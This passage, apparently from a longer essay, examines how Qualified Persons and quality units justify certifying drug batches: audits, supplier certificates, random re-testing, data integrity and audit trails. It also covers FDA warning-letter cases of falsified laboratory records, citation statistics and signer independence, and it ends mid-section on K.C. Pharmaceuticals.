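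The clearest case for ending this kind of reliance is when the Belgian QP learns from a complaint or an audit about a deviation that the Irish site should have reported. Annex 16 doesn't spell this out, but one unreported deviation casts doubt on many earlier batches, because the Belgian QP had been treating the absence of reports as evidence that nothing went wrong.

### Audits by third parties

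The QP rarely visits the factory that makes the paracetamol powder. EU law requires the tablet manufacturer to verify that the supplier follows GMP, either itself or through a contractor, and EMA expects it to do this by audit. A certificate from a government inspectorate can help the company decide whom to audit first but cannot replace the audit. A remote review of documents is acceptable only as a temporary measure.

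If a contractor does the audit, the QP must ensure that someone has assessed and approved the report in writing. EMA wants the assessment to cover whether the auditors were competent, whether they stayed long enough and whether the supplier's corrective actions are adequate. The report must record which activities the auditors did not cover and any relevant area they could not enter.

The assessment must also deal with conflicts of interest. EMA's examples include auditors who are paid only if the site passes, former employees of the site who may review documents they once approved, and a firm that sells the same report to several of the supplier's customers. The QP needs the full report to judge these conflicts. Under UK government guidance for veterinary manufacturers, the authorisation holder may not withhold the full report from a contract manufacturer's QP.

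The rules on audits bar the QP from releasing the product without knowing that the auditors made a positive recommendation. If a conflict of interest is discovered later, the QP may have to reassess an audit report they have already relied on.

A sound audit can also fail to cover the point at issue. When the current Annex 16 took effect, importers had to show that their audits covered how foreign factories took samples for EU testing, but some older reports did not mention it. In MHRA's *Annex 16 QP certification and batch release* (2017), an inspector advised importers to record this gap formally and, until the next audit, look for other support, such as a sampling procedure that the certifying site had approved.

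Annex 16 bases the interval between audits on a risk assessment. The auditors propose a date for the next audit, and later audits may focus on the areas of highest risk. Reliance should lapse if that date passes without an audit, or earlier if the supplier changes its process or has a serious quality problem.

Companies do not always get the supplier audits they want. In a submission reproduced in EMA's *Overview of comments received on recommendations in report on lessons learnt* (2020), the Association of the European Self-Care Industry, a trade body, reported that some suppliers were reluctant to allow even two days for an audit and that a three-year audit cycle was sometimes hard to keep. Other suppliers limited access to documents or parts of the site, charged fees of, for example, £5,000, or made several customers come at once. Some refused audits altogether because the customer bought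 too little.

A full two-day audit every three years can be informative, even though it covers only two days in about 1,100, because a factory cannot easily fabricate three years of maintenance and training records at short notice. But the refusals are a serious problem, because a small company with little buying power may have the weakest evidence about its supplier, and its QP still signs the same certificate as every other QP.

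### Re-testing samples taken abroad

Imported batches normally need testing inside the EU, but the foreign factory is allowed to take the samples. It might pick tablets it knows are good, or the samples might fly to Europe in a cool box while the batch spends five weeks in a hot shipping container.

The European Commission therefore requires several checks before a QP can rely on such samples. The importer must audit the manufacturing site, including its sampling, and compare samples taken at the factory with samples taken after the batch arrives. It must then keep re-testing samples from randomly chosen imported batches. The MHRA adds that the manufacturer should not know in advance which batches the importer will choose. If it did, it could take care over those batches and neglect the rest.

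The formula for finding a bad tablet in a sample also applies to random re-testing. Suppose that the importer re-tests one batch in ten, chosen at random, and that at some point the factory's samples stop representing its batches. If a re-test always reveals the discrepancy, the importer has a 65% chance of finding it within 10 batches of the change and a 95% chance within 29. On average, the importer finds it at the tenth batch, when the nine before it have probably gone on sale. If the importer re-tested half the batches, it would find the discrepancy at the second batch on average.

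So periodic re-testing does little to protect against the first bad batch. It does limit how long the QP can keep relying on bad samples, and the company can calculate that limit in advance and decide whether it is tolerable.

A confirmed out-of-specification result, or any other unexpected one, triggers a review. The MHRA counts a shift in the trend as unexpected, so even a result within the limits can trigger a review. The company must find out which result is right, whether other batches are affected and whether it can still rely on the foreign samples. The supervisory authority should also be told.

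This is probably the best designed of the mechanisms here. The company knows in advance what kind of evidence would undermine its reliance on the supplier, and it collects that evidence in a way the supplier can't predict.

### QPs who are seldom in the factory

Small companies often hire a contract QP, who may also work for several other firms. According to the *QP Code of Practice*, a contract QP has the same duties as an employed one and must spend enough time on site to fulfil them and to stay informed about the site's GMP compliance. The company must allow the QP free access to people, documents, premises and computer systems, and the QP should be present for inspections.

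The code gives no minimum number of days, which seems right because two contract QPs who each visit one day a month can gather very different evidence. One might spend the day in an office signing the register, while the other walks through production, reads the open deviations and asks operators what has gone wrong since the last visit.

The days when the QP is absent are a harder problem. The code requires that the QP be informed of any relevant events on those days, but somebody at the company decides what is relevant, so the QP depends on staff to report their own mistakes. Reading the deviation log instead of a summary would help, and the code's rule on free access gives the QP grounds to insist on it. A contract QP who certifies without adequate oversight may be guilty of professional misconduct, as an employed QP would be.

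In *Maintaining control* (2020), published just before the pandemic, the MHRA stated that UK rules do not require a QP to be at the site to certify a batch. But the company must describe and control remote certification in its quality system, and the QP must have accurate, up-to-date information. The QP must also show that they are fulfilling their wider duties, which the MHRA thinks requires a regular presence at the site and an active role in managing quality. Inspectors look for evidence of both. If the QP is a contractor, the technical agreement should specify how often they visit the site.

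The April 2025 edition of the UK code adds little to this. It accepts that home working is increasingly common and says that the QP's responsibilities stay the same. EMA took a similar position in July 2023, subject to national rules, but it requires the QP to be physically within the European Economic Area or Northern Ireland when certifying.

The MHRA's guidance lists about 15 kinds of information that the QP needs. *Survey of qualified persons on remote certification* (Kissel and Cockburn, 2021) reports what more than 300 members of the European QP Association thought of that list in March 2020. Only four items were considered essential by over 90% of them: batch records, test results, relevant deviations and out-of-specification reports. Fewer than 80% considered the marketing authorisation and changes to it essential. Up to half did not think access was essential for the other nine items,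 which include audit reports, validation summaries and technical agreements.

This is a little worrying, because the four popular items mostly describe the batch, while the neglected ones provide much of the QP's evidence that the people who wrote the batch record are competent. But a QP who read the audit report last month doesn't need to reopen it for each batch, and some respondents may have answered with that in mind. Kissel and Cockburn accept that there may be good reasons for this, but conclude that some QPs are taking too great a compliance risk. They also advise against remote certification for a QP who is new to the job or the product.

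That advice seems sound. A QP who knows the factory well loses little by signing at home, and signing in an on-site office would teach little to one who has never seen the granulation room.

### A supplier's certificate that nobody checked

A drum of powder delivered to a tablet factory usually comes with a certificate of analysis, which reports the supplier's test results. US rules let the manufacturer accept these results instead of repeating all the tests, on two conditions quoted in an FDA presentation on toxic contaminants. The manufacturer must do at least one specific identity test of its own, and it must establish that the supplier's analyses are reliable by validating the supplier's results "at appropriate intervals".

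A company might fully test the first several deliveries of paracetamol and compare its results with the certificates. If the two agree, it could test only the identity of each delivery and repeat the full comparison once a year. If a comparison failed, the company would have to stop relying on the certificates and go back to testing everything.

In October 2025, FDA investigators inspected the factory of Yangzhou H&R Plastic Daily Chemical, a Chinese contract manufacturer of an over-the-counter drug. The FDA's *Warning Letter 320-26-54* (18 March 2026) records that the firm did not adequately test the identity of incoming ingredients and accepted suppliers' certificates without establishing that the suppliers' analyses were reliable.

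The later stages could not make up for this. The firm had not validated its process, its release procedures covered only appearance, colour and weight, and it did not adequately test the finished product for the identity or strength of the active ingredient. If a supplier had sent the wrong white powder with the right certificate, the firm might well have made it into a product, released it and shipped it to the United States without anyone noticing. The FDA did not report that this had happened.

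The agency also found that the quality unit had failed to ensure an adequate stability programme, complete batch records and proper examination of labels. It added that even in a unit of "one or only a few", those people are still accountable for overseeing all systems and procedures and for reviewing the results of manufacture. The FDA did not expect them to do everything themselves. It told the firm to give the unit enough authority and resources, and held executive management responsible for fixing the problems. A small unit may rely on others as much as a large one does, but it needs the same evidence to justify that reliance.

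The FDA did not forbid the firm to use suppliers' certificates, but asked how it would establish their reliability through initial validation and periodic re-validation. It also asked the firm to commit to testing the identity of every delivery, and to test retained samples of every unexpired batch sold in the United States. When it wrote the letter, the FDA had received no reply to the inspection findings and had already put the firm's drugs on an import alert in February.

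Unchecked certificates have contributed to many deaths. Diethylene glycol is a toxic industrial chemical that sometimes contaminates or replaces glycerol, a common ingredient of syrups. EMA counts at least 30 incidents in the past 90 years involving this chemical or its relative ethylene glycol. In past cases, the syrup makers relied on suppliers' certificates without fully testing the ingredient. According to FDA findings reported by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, the certificate was often a copy on the distributor's letterhead, so the buyer could not tell who had made or tested the glycerol. EMA now expects manufacturers to test every container for identity and for these contaminants unless they can scientifically justify doing less.

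*Testing for ethylene glycol, diethylene glycol and methanol*, a trade article, reports that FDA warning letters have much more often cited failures to test starting materials since 2023. The increase may partly reflect closer attention from the FDA, which issued new guidance on these contaminants that year.

### Signatures that rest on other signatures

The glycerol cases suggest an objection to the whole arrangement. The QP signs because another QP confirmed, that QP signed because the head of production had signed, and the head of production signed because an operator had initialled a form. The auditor's report and the supplier's certificate are signatures too. If each person checks only that the previous one has signed, the last signature contains no more information than the first.

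Suppose an operator makes a serious error in one batch in 100, and three more people sign after the operator. If they only check for an earlier signature, one certificate in 100 is still wrong. If each examines the work independently and catches half of the remaining errors, the figure falls to one in 800, though the paperwork could look identical in both cases.

Defenders of the system can reply that audits and re-tests add direct checks at known points in the chain of signatures. An auditor inspects the supplier's factory in person, and an analyst in Europe tests tablets from a batch that the manufacturer did not choose. Neither has to rely on the previous signature. On this view, Yangzhou H&R is an example of a chain with almost no such checks, and the FDA's demands would add some.

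This reply works well against problems that somebody has thought to test for. A known method can detect diethylene glycol in glycerol, so a manufacturer that tests every container barely depends on the supplier's honesty. Periodic checks also work if the company can accept what might get through between them.

Relying on other people's work is less effective against problems that nobody has foreseen. In 2018, regulators learned that some valsartan, a widely used blood pressure medicine, contained NDMA, a probable carcinogen. The impurities may have been present for up to four years, according to FDA's *Laboratory analysis of valsartan products*. Companies tested and released batches throughout that time, but the routine tests were not designed to find NDMA, so repeating them on every batch would not have revealed it. The FDA had to develop a new method, according to American Pharmaceutical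 Review's *FDA Releases Statement on Valsartan Investigation*. In a statement quoted in PharmTech's *FDA Expands NDMA Investigation to All ARB Class Drugs*, the agency also admitted that neither regulators nor industry had fully understood how NDMA could form in the process.

Audits might have done better. European regulators later traced the problem partly to suppliers that did not understand their own processes well enough, investigated quality problems inadequately and had weak contamination controls, according to EMA's *Concept paper on the revision of the guidelines on Good Manufacturing Practice* (2026). An auditor who had never heard of NDMA could still have noticed a poor investigation. The official review called for more effective audits of the companies that make active substances, according to Bioprocess Online (2020). EMA now plans to make its validation guide mandatory for those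 companies.

But auditors can only examine what suppliers let them see. In comments EMA collected on that review, the self-care association argued that the authorisation holder "needs to be able to rely fully" on the supplier under the two procedures by which suppliers submit confidential details of their process to regulators. EFPIA, another industry federation, asked for a rule requiring suppliers under one of those procedures to share more with their customers. For the confidential part of the process, the QP has little more than a signature and whatever the regulator's assessors noticed.

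The reply is therefore partly right. A QP with recent, thorough audits and unpredictable re-tests has good grounds for relying on a long chain of people, at least for known kinds of failure, and can estimate how long some of those failures would go unnoticed. A QP whose supplier refuses audits has much weaker grounds, however many signatures are in the file. A re-test is also harder to cheat than an audit, because the analyst measures the tablets themselves, while an auditor spends much of the visit reading records that the supplier's staff may have falsified.

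## Whether the records behind a signature show what happened

A QP or a quality unit learns about a batch almost entirely from records. If those records are false, reading them carefully makes the signer more confident without making the certificate more accurate. Regulators therefore have data integrity rules, which govern the records themselves.

### What a trustworthy record looks like

The FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), the US guidance on data integrity, defines it as the completeness, consistency and accuracy of data. It lists five attributes that data should have, known as ALCOA: attributable, legible, contemporaneously recorded, original or a true copy, and accurate. The guidance is not binding, but much of it explains binding regulations.

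| Attribute | What it means when the laboratory tests our tablets | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attributable | The record identifies who ran the test and who changed anything afterwards. | Three analysts share one login. |
| Legible | A reviewer can read every entry, including the ones crossed out. | Correction fluid covers the first figure. |
| Contemporaneous | The analyst writes down each weight while weighing. | The analyst fills in Monday's weights on Friday. |
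| Original | The company keeps the first recording or a true copy of it. | The analyst copies figures from a scrap of paper into a notebook and throws the scrap away. |
| Accurate | The entry matches what happened. | The analyst writes down a weight without using the balance. |

All five attributes describe entries that exist, so a record can have every one of them and still mislead because somebody left an entry out. That is why the FDA's definition starts with completeness. US rules require laboratory records to include complete data from all tests, whether they passed or failed.

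### Original data, summary and audit trail

Many of the tests in FDA warning letters use chromatography. An analyst injects a dissolved sample into an instrument, which separates the sample's components and draws a peak for each one. The area under the paracetamol peak, for example, shows how much paracetamol the sample contained. High performance liquid chromatography (HPLC) carries the sample in a liquid, and gas chromatography carries it as a vapour.

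One injection leaves three kinds of record. The original data is the computer file with the whole trace, along with the time, the instrument, the settings and the analyst's user name. The summary is the figure the analyst copies into the batch record, such as 498 mg. The audit trail is the computer's log of who created, changed or deleted a record, and when.

The signer usually sees the summary. A second chemist could check the figure by recalculating it from the original data. But the original data for one injection can't show whether the analyst made four others, so the reviewer also needs the audit trail.

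A printout of the trace is a poor substitute for the electronic file. An analyst can make a peak larger or smaller by moving the line that marks its bottom, and someone who has only the printout cannot try a different line. The printout may also leave out the part of the trace where a contaminant would show. The FDA does not accept printouts in place of the electronic file for instruments of this kind, but it does accept them from a simple balance, where the printout may be the original record.

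Leaving out results can make a record very misleading even if every figure in it is real. Suppose our tablets contain only 470 mg of paracetamol, 5 mg below the limit, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 mg. A single measurement reads 475 mg or more about 16% of the time, so an honest laboratory that measures once catches 84% of such batches. If the analyst measures up to five times and reports only the first passing figure, the chance of a pass rises to 1 − 0.84^5, or about 58%. With ten attempts it is about 82%. When a batch passes, its record shows one passing result, however many measurements the analyst made.

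The FDA calls this "testing into compliance" and prohibits it. A laboratory may discard a result only with a documented scientific justification, and it must still give the quality unit that result and the investigation that explains it.

The FDA also expects whoever reviews a record to review its audit trail, much as they would look at crossed-out entries on paper. Where the rules require a review of the record before release, that review includes the audit trail. Companies can check less important logs, such as those on an instrument's operating status, at intervals that depend on the risk.

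Sign-off can fail because the signer never opens the original data, because someone corrupted the evidence before it reached the signer, or because nobody did the review that the signature stands for. Several of the firms below failed in more than one of these ways.

### Original data that nobody opened

Shimoga Chemicals, the Indian firm with the arbitrary sampling, is the plainest case of a signer who did not look. FDA investigators visited in January 2026 and found that staff had made injections that did not appear in the laboratory's batch records, according to the FDA's *Shimoga Chemicals MARCS-CMS 727904* (2026). One of them was an assay, the test for the amount of active ingredient, on batch CC/005/24-25 of clomiphene citrate. The result was out of specification. The batch record contained the result of a different injection, evidently a passing one. (The FDA blacked out both figures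 and the limits, so outsiders cannot tell how badly the first one failed.)

Shimoga had no procedure for reviewing electronic data, and its quality unit did not review any. The unit released the batch, and the firm sold it in the United States.

In February the firm admitted to undocumented trial injections, unreported data, discarded printouts and poor review of electronic records. It promised to re-examine all its US batches, including the electronic data, and mentioned hiring an outside expert. It recalled the ingredient on 14 May. On 2 June the FDA put the firm on an import alert, which lets the agency stop the firm's drugs at the border, and the warning letter followed on 13 July.

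The failing assay may have been a laboratory mistake, but nobody investigated it at the time. The FDA complained that even after the inspection, the firm had not committed to a formal investigation of this batch.

A diligent signer probably could not have noticed the problem from the batch record, which contained a plausible figure and no sign of another one. The laboratory's history offered a better clue, because Shimoga had documented no investigations of out-of-specification results or unusual trends, and no laboratory incidents, for at least two years.

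Two years without an incident is a suspiciously good record. Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 tests in that time, and one in 200 involves an error that staff ought to report, such as a bad dilution. The chance of no incidents is 0.995^1000, which is less than 1%. Shimoga may have run far fewer tests, but the number is unknown because the FDA also blacked out the number of batches. Still, a signer who sees no failures for two years should ask how the laboratory handles failures.

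Comparing the instrument's list of injections with the results in the batch record would have exposed the fault and caught the failing assay before the batch left the factory. If the instrument made nine injections and the record accounts for eight, somebody has to explain the ninth. The comparison doesn't require reprocessing any data, and the signer can delegate it to anyone competent who did not run the tests.

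Another warning sign was that the analyst who made the unreported injections had no documented training in laboratory work or CGMP. A quality unit that checked the training records would have had a reason to look more closely at that analyst's work, although a well-trained analyst can also leave out a result.

### Evidence that staff destroyed, altered or invented

Comparing the batch record with the instrument's list works only if the list is complete. The FDA's *Ava Inc. MARCS-CMS 721180* (2026) describes an October 2025 inspection of Ava Inc., a drug maker in Willowbrook, Illinois. The firm used one shared username and password for the HPLC equipment that tested drugs for impurities, and analysts had administrator rights that let them modify and delete data. Investigators found several deleted gas chromatography sequences (programmed series of injections) in a computer's recycle bin, including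 some from stability studies.

Ava's analysts also made trial injections of the product they were testing. One trial injection of a part-finished solution gave a result above the specification. After a second trial, the analyst repeated the test from another position in the instrument, got a result within the limits and reported it. Nobody investigated the failure, and the laboratory notebook didn't record how the analyst had prepared the failing sample. In another case, both results passed and the analyst reported the more favourable one.

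The firm replied that the trial injections were meant to check the equipment's condition. Laboratories do need to check their equipment, but they don't need a sample from the batch under test to do it. Under the FDA's 2018 guidance, laboratories should check an instrument with a standard solution. If they use an actual drug sample, it must be a well-characterised one from a different batch.

Ava blamed an employee for deleting files against procedure, and said a software update had let users bypass the access restrictions. Blaming the employee is less convincing for the trial injections, because the firm's written procedure for gas chromatography required analysts to run one before each sequence and leave the results out of the raw data. Anyone in the quality unit who had read that procedure critically could have seen the problem.

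The audit trail for an infrared spectrometer, which identifies substances by how they absorb light, showed no activity from 23 to 30 September 2025. According to the usage log and the test records, staff had tested drugs on it that week. The FDA did not say whether the audit trail had failed or the tests had not taken place, though an analyst told the investigators that the system often crashed. A signer with no knowledge of spectroscopy could have found the contradiction by comparing the audit trail with the other records.

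Individual logins would have helped, and so would giving administrator rights to someone outside the laboratory, as the FDA recommends. With a shared login, even a perfect audit trail can show only when a file was deleted, not who deleted it. The FDA also expects chromatography software to save data after every injection, so that an analyst can't wait until the end of a sequence before deciding which results to keep. Ava had none of this working properly and no written procedure for reviewing audit trails, so its quality unit would probably have missed the problem even if nobody had deleted anything.

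Paper records are easy to destroy. When an FDA investigator arrived at Tentamus India, a contract testing laboratory in Hyderabad, in August 2025, staff were trying to remove two large garbage bags. According to the FDA's *Tentamus India Private Limited MARCS-CMS 720463* (2026), the bags held torn analytical records, including chromatography results and spreadsheets from the validation of an impurity test. The official file for that validation contained only handwritten values, and the original data was in the bags. Staff also recorded results, changes to test methods and deviations in personal diaries.

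Tentamus answered that the torn validation documents did not concern drugs for the United States. The FDA was not persuaded, because the laboratory used the same procedures, equipment and practices for everything it tested. The FDA's reasoning seems right, because if an analyst tears up inconvenient results for one customer, every other customer has reason to doubt their own results.

The person who signs for a batch tested at Tentamus works for a different company and may see only the laboratory's report. The signer had no way of knowing about the bags or the diaries, but one of the findings should have been visible from outside the laboratory. In September 2023 the laboratory reported that a sample contained too many microorganisms to count. It then issued two revised reports, on 30 September and 3 November, giving a passing result for the same sample and test date. It had no investigation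 or other document to justify the change.

A customer who received all three reports had good reason to ask what had happened. But Tentamus told the FDA that its customer had instructed it not to investigate out-of-specification results, because the testing was for information only. If so, the customer knew about the failure and chose not to find out more. The FDA replied that an agreement with a client does not override the laboratory's duty to investigate.

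Companies protect paper records by counting the pages. The quality unit can issue bound notebooks with numbered pages, or numbered sets of blank forms, and check afterwards that every page has come back. Staff have to keep spoiled forms, with a written reason for replacing them. This would expose a missing page but not a private diary, because diaries aren't included in the count. To find one, an auditor has to walk around the laboratory and look at what people are writing on. An auditor could also ask for the printout behind a handwritten value, which at Tentamus was in a garbage bag.

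The hardest case is a record of something that never happened. Laboratorios Jaloma, in Guadalajara, Mexico, makes over-the-counter drugs. The FDA's *Laboratorios Jaloma S.A. de C.V. MARCS-CMS 725939* (2026) reports that a microbiologist there had recorded collecting routine samples and then, under questioning, admitted never taking them. The microbiologist also admitted to routinely counting colonies before the required incubation period ended. Colonies take time to become visible, so an early count tends to be low.

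Such a record can be attributable, legible and complete but still inaccurate, and a reader can't check its accuracy from the page. Jaloma's electronic records were little help either. The firm had not switched on the audit trail for its gas chromatograph, the data files had the wrong dates, several files were missing, and the firm had no backup.

Jaloma responded by adding spaces for start and end times to its incubator logbook, training its staff and promising internal audits. The new spaces might discourage someone who cuts the incubation short out of habit, but they would do very little about someone who invents samples, because that person can invent times as well. The FDA rejected the response mainly because the firm had not checked which of its existing data were valid. It had put the firm on an import alert in April 2026, a month before the letter.

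To expose an invented sample, someone has to compare the record with a physical trace that the work would have left. Each sample uses up a container and a culture plate, so a laboratory that records 50 samples but has used only 30 plates cannot have cultured them all. A supervisor can also check the incubator. Tentamus's own staff did this in July 2025 and found that plates were missing from an incubator, although somebody had recorded in the logbook that they were put there. But the finding was recorded on an unofficial form outside the system for tracking deviations, so the quality unit could not follow it up through that system.

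A QP can also watch people work. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA official details top GMP violations cited in inspection reports*, quotes FDA investigator Simone Pitts on why inspectors watch a process for much longer than five minutes. She says everyone behaves well at first, but then they forget and return to their usual routine. A QP who regularly spends time in the factory can do the same, with the advantage that staff are more used to the QP than to an inspector.

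### Signatures with no review behind them

In the cases so far, the signer could claim that others had misled them. In other cases the signature itself is at fault, because someone signed without reviewing anything or signed in another person's name. Detection then depends on what a colleague or an auditor could notice.

The FDA's *Enprani Co., Ltd. MARCS-CMS 580548* (2019) describes batch records that Enprani, a South Korean maker of over-the-counter products, had pre-printed as approved. The records indicated that assay results were within specification before anyone had entered the results. The quality unit did not review the entire batch record, including raw data and calculations, before deciding whether to release the batch.

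Sometimes there were also no results to review. Staff admitted that they had stopped testing for the active ingredient after 15 September 2017 because earlier batches had passed consistently. The firm had reported that batches made in 2017 and 2018 met the specifications for assay, lead and arsenic, but it could not produce the raw data.

Enprani's reason for stopping resembles the argument for real-time release testing, but the firm had neither validated its processes nor set up a programme to monitor them. It also concealed the change, which it could have disclosed by writing "Complies if tested".

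Anyone who looked at an unused form at Enprani could have seen the fault. Requiring the quality unit to approve form designs would not have been enough, because a unit that accepts pre-printed approvals may also accept a form that contains them. An electronic system that blocks approval until staff have entered the results would have been a stronger control. An outside auditor who asked for the raw data behind a single batch would have discovered the missing tests.

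*FDA Warns Pan Over Data Integrity, Sanitation Issues* (Mezher, 2016) quotes the agency's finding that a production manager at Pan Drugs, an Indian maker of active ingredients, admitted to falsifying colleagues' signatures in the fields for preparing, reviewing, approving and authorising records. The quality unit had missed data integrity problems in 11 batch production records that the investigator examined. On the first day of the inspection, a warehouse supervisor tore pages out of an annual report and pocketed them, but eventually handed them over.

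Three independent reviewers who each catch half of the remaining errors can cut an error rate from one in 100 to one in 800. If one manager signs for all three, the rate stays at one in 100, but the record looks as though the reviews took place. This is worse than a form with one signature field, because the next person to rely on the record will think several people checked the batch.

Signs of such a forgery may include similar handwriting across the signatures, or a signature from someone who was on holiday at the time. A quick test would be to ask one of the supposed signers about a batch they had apparently approved the week before. Electronic signatures make forgery harder if each person has their own credentials, but might make it easier if staff share passwords. The FDA advises firms to document how they identify the person who signed.

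The FDA placed Pan's factory on an import alert on 8 December 2015, five days after the inspection ended, according to BioPharm International's *Pan Drugs Limited Receives FDA Warning Letter* (2016). The public warning letter came more than eight months later.

People sometimes sign for someone else without meaning to deceive. In a letter to Vital Laboratories, another ingredient maker, the FDA objected that supervisors had signed records for the operators who carried out critical steps. The firm offered the operators gloves and bilingual batch records, so its explanation may have been that they had dirty hands or could not read the forms. The effect on the record is much the same as when the signer does mean to deceive. If something went wrong during one of those steps, an investigator would question the supervisor, who may not have seen the step.

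Some approvals leave hardly any record. BioPharma Dive reported that Seindni, a South Korean skin-product company, admitted it regularly made release decisions over the phone and had no procedures for documenting how batches were made. The FDA counts an email authorising a release as a CGMP record, which its investigators may read, but they have no record of a phone call to read unless somebody writes it down.

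Pre-signing is a milder version of what Enprani did. At Tentamus, investigators found five blank maintenance forms already signed and dated in the space for the person who did the work. They also watched the laboratory manager sign records in August 2025 and date them to March. The FDA had cited the laboratory for similar practices in earlier inspections. Someone who signs a blank form cannot attest to work that hasn't happened yet, so the signature is not evidence that the work was done, even if someone later does it properly.

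### How many failures the FDA counts

The FDA publishes a yearly spreadsheet of the regulations its investigators cite on Form 483s. The latest one listed on the FDA's *Inspection Observations* page covers fiscal year 2025, which ended in September 2025. GMP Insiders' *FY 2025 FDA Inspection Observations*, a trade analysis, finds 2,837 drug citations in that year's file. Pitts presented the 2024 figures below.

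| US regulation | What investigators cited | FY2024 | FY2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| § 211.22(d) | The quality unit's procedures were not in writing or staff did not follow them | 184 | 243 |
| § 211.192 | The firm did not properly investigate discrepancies or failures | 116 | 164 |
| § 211.160(b) | Laboratory controls were not scientifically sound | 109 | 121 |
| § 211.68(b) | Controls over computer systems and records were weak | Not given | 87 |

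Citations against the quality unit rose by 32%, but the rate stayed at about 19 per 100 inspections because the FDA also carried out more inspections. It made 1,248 in 2025, up from 972 the year before, according to its *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality*. The rate of citations for poor investigations rose from about 12 to 13 per 100 inspections. These rates are rough, because the spreadsheets leave out forms that investigators prepare by hand, and the citation and inspection figures may not cover exactly the same inspections.

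These figures have no line for data integrity because no single regulation covers it. The FDA cited Ava under the rules on computer controls, laboratory records and the quality unit, and Tentamus under those on the quality unit, investigations and recording work as it is done. Adding up the lines would count some firms several times and include many problems unrelated to false records. It could also miss firms like Shimoga, which makes an active ingredient, because the FDA's letter to it does not cite the numbered regulations for finished drugs.

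The citation category for the quality unit is also broader than it looks. A firm whose conscientious quality unit failed to write down one procedure could receive the same citation as a firm whose quality unit signs everything.

Counts of warning letters also have problems. Bioprocess Online (2025) found that letters posted in 2025 contained 54 citations of the sections on the quality unit's authority and responsibilities, and 22 of the section on record review and investigation. *The paperwork problem* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 94% of letters to drug firms cite recordkeeping. That figure is weak evidence of how often records are false, because Mahoney wrote the article for Kivo, a software vendor, and recordkeeping covers both missing dates and forged tests.

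The total number of warning letters is also a poor measure, because it can rise without any change in factories. Drug warning letters rose from 167 in fiscal 2024 to 249 in fiscal 2025, but Reed Smith's *FDA inspections in 2025* attributes the increase largely to a crackdown on deceptive advertising in September 2025.

### The limits of warning letters as evidence

A false record leads to a warning letter only if the FDA inspects the factory, the investigators find the problem and the agency decides to send one. In fiscal 2025, the FDA listed 5,953 sites that make drugs for the US market, and the agency and its foreign partners carried out 1,309 inspections. Even if no site was inspected twice, more than three-quarters had no inspection that year. Nobody knows what share of the falsification investigators find at the sites they visit, but if it is half, they uncover little more than a tenth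 of all falsification in a year.

Investigators probably find mostly the clumsy cases. Ava's deleted sequences were still in the recycle bin, Tentamus was taking out its garbage bags as the investigator arrived, and Jaloma's microbiologist confessed. A laboratory that invented consistent results, kept its logs in order and trained its staff to say nothing would be much harder to catch, so the letters may make falsification look easier to detect than it is.

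The FDA does not choose factories at random either, but picks them for routine inspection according to risk. The FDA's *Inspections* page warns against treating a long gap between visits as a sign of quality, good or bad. Of the 1,309 inspections, 18% ended in the most serious classification, "official action indicated", but this is weak evidence about uninspected factories. The share was 8% in China and almost 22% in the United States, a statistically significant difference. Chinese factories may be better run, but the two groups could also differ in what they make or in why the FDA chose them.

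There is also no comparison group. Suppose that 90% of firms with warning letters for false records had never reviewed an audit trail. That would be evidence that such reviews prevent falsification only if the share were lower among firms without letters. The case for reviewing audit trails rests instead on explaining how a review would have caught a particular fault, as it would have at Shimoga.

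Catching a false record rarely produces a public document. If a QP opens the original data, finds a missing injection and rejects the batch, the company records the rejection internally and no regulator publishes a letter about it. The letters therefore provide no way to calculate how often signers catch false records, or whether QPs catch more of them than quality units do.

The letters are much stronger evidence that certain failures are possible. One well-documented case is enough to show that a quality unit can release a batch with a failing result still on the computer. Several of these findings also do not depend only on the investigators' judgement, because Shimoga acknowledged the unreported data, and staff at Jaloma, Enprani and Pan admitted what they had done.

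They are weaker evidence of why the signers behaved as they did. The FDA did not name the person who approved a batch in any of the four letters from 2026, or say whether anyone had tried to stop one. A quality unit that never looked at the electronic data may have been careless, or its staff may have known that management would disapprove if they looked.

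## Independence, the power to refuse and personal liability

Even if an employee in Shimoga's quality unit had opened the electronic data and found the failing assay, that alone would not have kept the batch in the factory. The outcome would also have depended on whether the employee reported to the managers who wanted the sale, whether the employee could reject the batch, and what they stood to lose by approving it.

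People tend to call independence, authority and exposure "accountability", although signers often have some of these without the others. Independence means that the signer doesn't answer to the people who made the batch. Authority means that a batch the signer rejects stays rejected. Exposure means that the signer personally risks a penalty, such as a fine or the loss of a licence, for approving something they should have refused.

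The owner of a small firm who acts as its QP has full authority and full personal liability, but no independence. A large American quality unit, by contrast, is separate from production and can reject batches. But the FDA addresses its warning letters to the firm, so an employee of the unit who carelessly approves a batch may face nothing worse than dismissal. A contract QP is formally an outsider, but one who earns most of their income from a single client may be less independent than a salaried QP with a secure post.

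### Who can stop a batch

The US quality unit can reject a batch outright, and the QP has much the same power because nobody may sell an uncertified batch. In both systems the batch stays where it is until somebody signs. A QP with doubts about our tablets doesn't have to prove that they are bad, and can leave the register blank. This puts the QP in a much stronger position than a safety officer who has to raise an alarm to stop a running production line.

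The *QP Code of Practice* requires QPs to refuse to certify types of product for which they lack the relevant experience or knowledge. They have duties to patients and the licensing authorities as well as to their employer. They must also tell senior executives about any problem that might prevent certification.

Refusing to certify a batch can still hurt the QP, because the company that loses the batch, or at least misses the delivery date, also decides the QP's pay. The code offers little beyond advice. QPs should raise the problem with senior management, and those under undue pressure can consult their professional body in confidence, preferably after telling the employer. The body can put them in touch with an experienced QP. The code does not protect a QP from dismissal, though employment law may.

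The company can also look for a QP who is easier to persuade. If two QPs at one site cannot settle a serious disagreement, under the code they take it to senior management, who may have a commercial interest in the outcome. A worried QP may also contact the regulator. The EU, unlike the US, requires companies to report an unexpected change of QP. This helps a little, because an inspector may ask why it happened.

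Even a modest cost can discourage people from asking for another review. The magazine SUCCESS describes an experiment on how managers oversee AI, in which 98% of the control group asked for an additional review when it was free and only 45% did when it had a cost. Rejecting a batch usually costs far more than a second review. A company that wants its signers to use their authority therefore has to limit what they personally lose by refusing, for example by not tying their bonuses to shipments.

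### K.C. Pharmaceuticals

K.C. Pharmaceuticals of Pomona, California, made sterile over-the-counter drugs by aseptic processing, in which staff put a sterile product into sterile containers and do not sterilise it again. Firms test such a line with media fills. Staff run the line as usual but fill the containers with a nutrient medium instead of the drug, then check for microbial growth. Growth suggests that the line could also be contaminating the drug.

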